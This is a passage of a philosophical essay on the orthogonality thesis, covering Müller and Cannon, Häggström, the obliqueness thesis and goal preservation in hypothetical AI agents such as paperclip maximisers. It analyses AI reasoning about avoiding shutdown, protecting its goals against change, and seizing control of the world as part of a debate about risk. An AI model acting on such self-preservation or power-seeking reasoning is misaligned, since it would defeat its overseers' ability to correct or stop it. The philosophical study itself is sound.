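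Defenders of the argument could reply that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough. Müller and Cannon answer that a brilliant chess program threatens nobody, because its information is limited to the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone turns it off. They compare this wider view to a general's. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, but a general has to keep asking what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

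They then imagine an AI that plays Go far better than any existing program. Both its admirers and its critics suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. If it is clever enough to have the first thought, it seems arbitrary to deny that it could have the second.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that such an AI could consider the thought that something is more important than winning at Go, but might correctly reject it. Intelligence helps us avoid false beliefs as well as find true ones, which is why clever people don't think the moon is made of green cheese. If "more important" means "leads to more wins at Go" to this AI, then the thought is false.

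He applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximiser that evaluates whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't outgrow its goal of maximising paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must always have been something like maximising paperclips until a worthier goal came along. This answer makes it impossible by definition for an agent to outgrow its final goal, just as Samuelson's definition of preference made it impossible for people to choose against their preferences. It would be better to say that an agent might outgrow its goal, but that being good at planning doesn't force it to.

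Häggström accepts that a paperclip maximiser could change its goal in special cases. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser starts to care about ecosystems, and promise a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. He concludes that all intelligence is instrumental, because even this decision serves a goal.

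### Moral facts

Häggström anticipates the complaint that he has defined "better" by the AI's own goal. According to *moral realism*, there are facts about what is good that don't depend on what anyone wants. If killing everyone is bad in that sense, a superintelligent AI would presumably discover this.

Whether learning a moral fact would change the AI's behaviour depends on what sort of fact it is. Häggström replaces "killing all humans has negative utility" with statements that don't depend on the AI's goal, such as that the killing would involve more violations of the Ten Commandments, or that it would leave less pleasure in the world after subtracting suffering. An AI could accept either statement and carry on, just as an atheist can agree that working on Sunday breaks a commandment and still do it. A moral fact could stop the AI only if knowing it created a motive. Häggström admits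 that moral realism leaves some questions open, but he doesn't think they defeat the argument about risk.

Müller and Cannon suggest that defenders of orthogonality may have to say that any goal is as good as any other, so that "maximise pain" is no worse than "minimise pain". Someone who believed this could hardly object to human extinction. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't require it. He can say that maximising pain is a terrible goal and that a very good planner could still have it.

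It is hard to say whether someone could be a superb planner without grasping moral facts in a way that motivates them. Planning among people requires knowing what they think is wrong. A swindler needs to know that his victims expect honesty, and will do better if he understands why, but he doesn't need to believe that he ought to be honest. A moral realist could reply that someone who sees how much his victims suffer and feels no reason to stop hasn't fully understood suffering. That may be true, but it is difficult to name a prediction he would get wrong as a result. Unless this lack of understanding makes his predictions or plans worse, it doesn't make him less intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

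Müller and Cannon can accept this, since they agree that the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence. They disagree with Häggström about whether instrumental intelligence would be enough to take control of the world. Häggström seems to have the stronger argument, because noticing that you can't win if someone turns you off looks like ordinary means–ends reasoning with a wider knowledge of the means.

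### Goals that shift as an agent learns

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, disputes a different part of the thesis with her *obliqueness thesis*. An oblique line is neither parallel nor perpendicular to another. Taylor claims that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's values but isn't independent of them either. Real agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with learning and values that learning doesn't change. People state their values using concepts that change as they learn more.

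For example, eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose someone had built an AI at that time to collect as much caloric as possible. Once it worked out that heat is the motion of tiny particles, it would have to decide whether to seek high temperatures, large amounts of energy, or nothing at all. Learning more would have changed its goal without anyone editing it.

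This is a good objection to drawing goals and intelligence as independent axes, but a weaker one to the argument from the minus sign. An AI that wanted to get rid of caloric would face the same difficulty at the same time, and if the first AI decided to seek high temperatures, the second could decide to seek low ones. Obliqueness may rule out some goals for a very intelligent agent, but it seems to rule out their opposites too.

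According to an April 2026 argument that builds on the philosopher Nick Land's work, the change also has a direction. On this view, a paperclip maximiser is possible, but we shouldn't expect a machine that keeps improving itself to keep pursuing something as petty as paperclips, and machines that value intelligence for its own sake will tend to win. The argument includes no claim that intelligent machines will be kind.

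One reason is that the goal would take work to maintain. "Paperclip" is a human concept for bits of bent wire, and a machine that rebuilt its theory of physics several times would have to keep translating the concept into its new terms. A rival that simply wanted more intelligence would have less translating to do. Another reason is an analogy with human history. Evolution gave us a desire for status and a habit of exploring the next valley, and these somehow led to chess and space rockets. If human goals broadened so much as people learned more, it would be odd for a far cleverer machine's goal to stay exactly the same.

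A small difference in growth rate can matter in a long competition. If two machines start with equal resources, and one's grow by 10% a year and the other's by 9%, the first will have about 2.5 times as much after 100 years and nearly 100 times as much after 500. But the paperclip maximiser's goal doesn't have to slow its growth. It could spend centuries acquiring computers and knowledge, as its rival does, and make its paperclips later. Until then it would need to store only a definition of a paperclip, which would take up hardly any more space as the machine grew. Bostrom lists storage as a reason for an agent to delete part of its goal, but only where the resources needed to store that part are large compared with the chance that it will ever matter.

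A single machine might also defeat all its rivals early, and then competition would no longer weed out its goal. The reply is that holding on to power would itself be hard, since the machine would have to watch for new threats and control any copies it made. That difficulty gives the machine a reason to stay intelligent, but much less clearly a reason to stop wanting paperclips.

The argument from April 2026 is therefore a forecast about which agents are likely, and it may turn out to be right. A machine that wanted as little intelligence as possible would soon lose to one with the opposite goal, but a machine could still have the losing goal.

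### Agents without final goals

*After Orthogonality*, an essay published in The Gradient in February 2026, questions whether rational agents have final goals. It argues that people act rationally by taking part in *practices*, such as mathematics or friendship, which have their own standards of good work. A mathematician tries to do excellent mathematics, rather than treating proofs as a means to some quantity called mathematical excellence. Excellent mathematics tends to lead to more of it, because other people can build on a good proof.

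The essay sums this up as promoting x "x-ingly". Someone who cares about honesty in this way wants more honesty in future but won't lie to bring it about. The essay's proposed rule for such an agent adds a score for the act itself to a score for the later acts it leads to, and sets a lower limit on the second score.

Suppose a politician can earn up to 10 points for how honest a statement is and up to 3 for how much it helps her be honest later. A lie that wins her an election and lets her run an honest government gets 0 + 3 = 3. The blunt truth gets 10 + 1 = 11. A slightly more tactful version gets 9 + 3 = 12, so she chooses that. She will be slightly less frank for a large benefit later, but she won't lie for it.

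The essay grants that such an agent can still count as maximising expected utility, with an odd-looking utility function. We can therefore negate that function. The politician would then choose the lie from the three statements, and her preferences would still satisfy the same axioms.

Reversing the sign of an objective may still make a practical difference that isn't reflected in the axioms. According to the essay, a practice can last only if acting well by its standards reliably makes it easier to act well later. Honesty seems to pass this test, because people who tell the truth earn trust, and trust makes it easier to be frank. Lying seems to fail it, because lies work only while people believe them. If so, an agent devoted to dishonesty would undermine its own aim in a way that an honest one wouldn't, and the two signs would not be equally stable.

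This is a reason to expect some opposites to be rarer than others, but it doesn't always favour the good one. Suspicion also spreads well. Someone who treats his neighbours as enemies soon gives them reason to treat him as one, which makes his suspicion look wise. An agent could therefore promote suspicion for a very long time by being suspicious of others.

The Gradient's essay also acknowledges a difficulty with its proposal. An AI devoted to doing mathematics mathematically wouldn't bribe or threaten anyone to advance the subject. But it might need more computing power for a proof, and it is hard to say when acquiring that power stops being part of doing mathematics. Opening a programming tool probably counts as part of the work, while taking over the Earth for its materials presumably doesn't. The essay argues that such an AI would also need general virtues like kindness and respect,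 which govern how it does everything else. It allows that agents with final goals may also be a natural kind of agent.

### Whether an agent may drop its goal

Bostrom and Häggström both expect a paperclip maximiser to protect its goal, because an agent that stops wanting paperclips will usually make fewer of them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality, or "means-rationality", doesn't require an agent to protect its goal.

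Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall, so she stops painting. According to the paper, she is never means-irrational, because she never fails to achieve a goal that she has at the time of failing.

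Broome's instrumental requirement seems to support this, because the traveller who won't buy a ticket can satisfy it by giving up on Venice. If giving up an end is always an acceptable way to avoid a conflict between ends and means, Marian has done nothing wrong by losing her end.

Critics reply that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows there won't be one unless she presses it. She has to keep the goal to achieve it, so she is refusing a necessary means to an end she still has. She can also violate Broome's requirement. If she intends the wall to be blue and believes that this depends on her intending to press the button, she must either intend to press it or stop intending the wall to be blue now. Knowing that she will lose that intention by morning doesn't entitle her to keep it until bedtime.

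The paper answers that people can be means-rational even if they set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have by the time they fail. Whether this is plausible depends on how an agent judges its future. Suppose an AI makes 10 paperclips on the first day and can then either keep its goal or switch to making 10 cakes a day for the remaining nine days.

| How the AI judges the ten days | Keeps its goal | Switches to cakes |
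|---|---|---|
| By the number of paperclips | 100 | 10 |
| By how much it makes of whatever it wants each day | 100 | 100 |
| By how often it fails at a goal it still has | 0 failures | 0 failures |

An AI that judges outcomes by how many paperclips they contain will protect its goal. An AI that judges each day's outcomes by whatever it wants that day won't mind switching to cakes, and would be eager to switch to something easier, such as printing full stops, if it could make a million of them a day. The paper's view is closest to the last row. The claim is only that dropping its goal would not be a failure of means-rationality, not that an AI will do so.

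The first row seems to describe most ordinary wanting. A father who wants his daughter to have enough to eat wants her fed whether or not he goes on caring about it. If he knew that she would go hungry once he stopped caring, taking a drug that ended his concern for her would be a very poor way to pursue his aim. The last row fits other aims better. Someone who plans to eat cake at a party usually wants to eat it only if she still feels like it then, and she loses nothing if her appetite goes.

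The paper is right that having a final goal doesn't settle what kind of goal it is, so not every intelligent agent has to protect its goal. But the paperclip maximiser in the standard example wants there to be paperclips, whatever it may come to want later. On the paper's account, it could reverse its goal, then melt paperclips, and be means-rational throughout. By expected utility theory, reversing the goal would be a mistake, because the maximiser would still want paperclips when it chose an option that it knew would lead to fewer of them.
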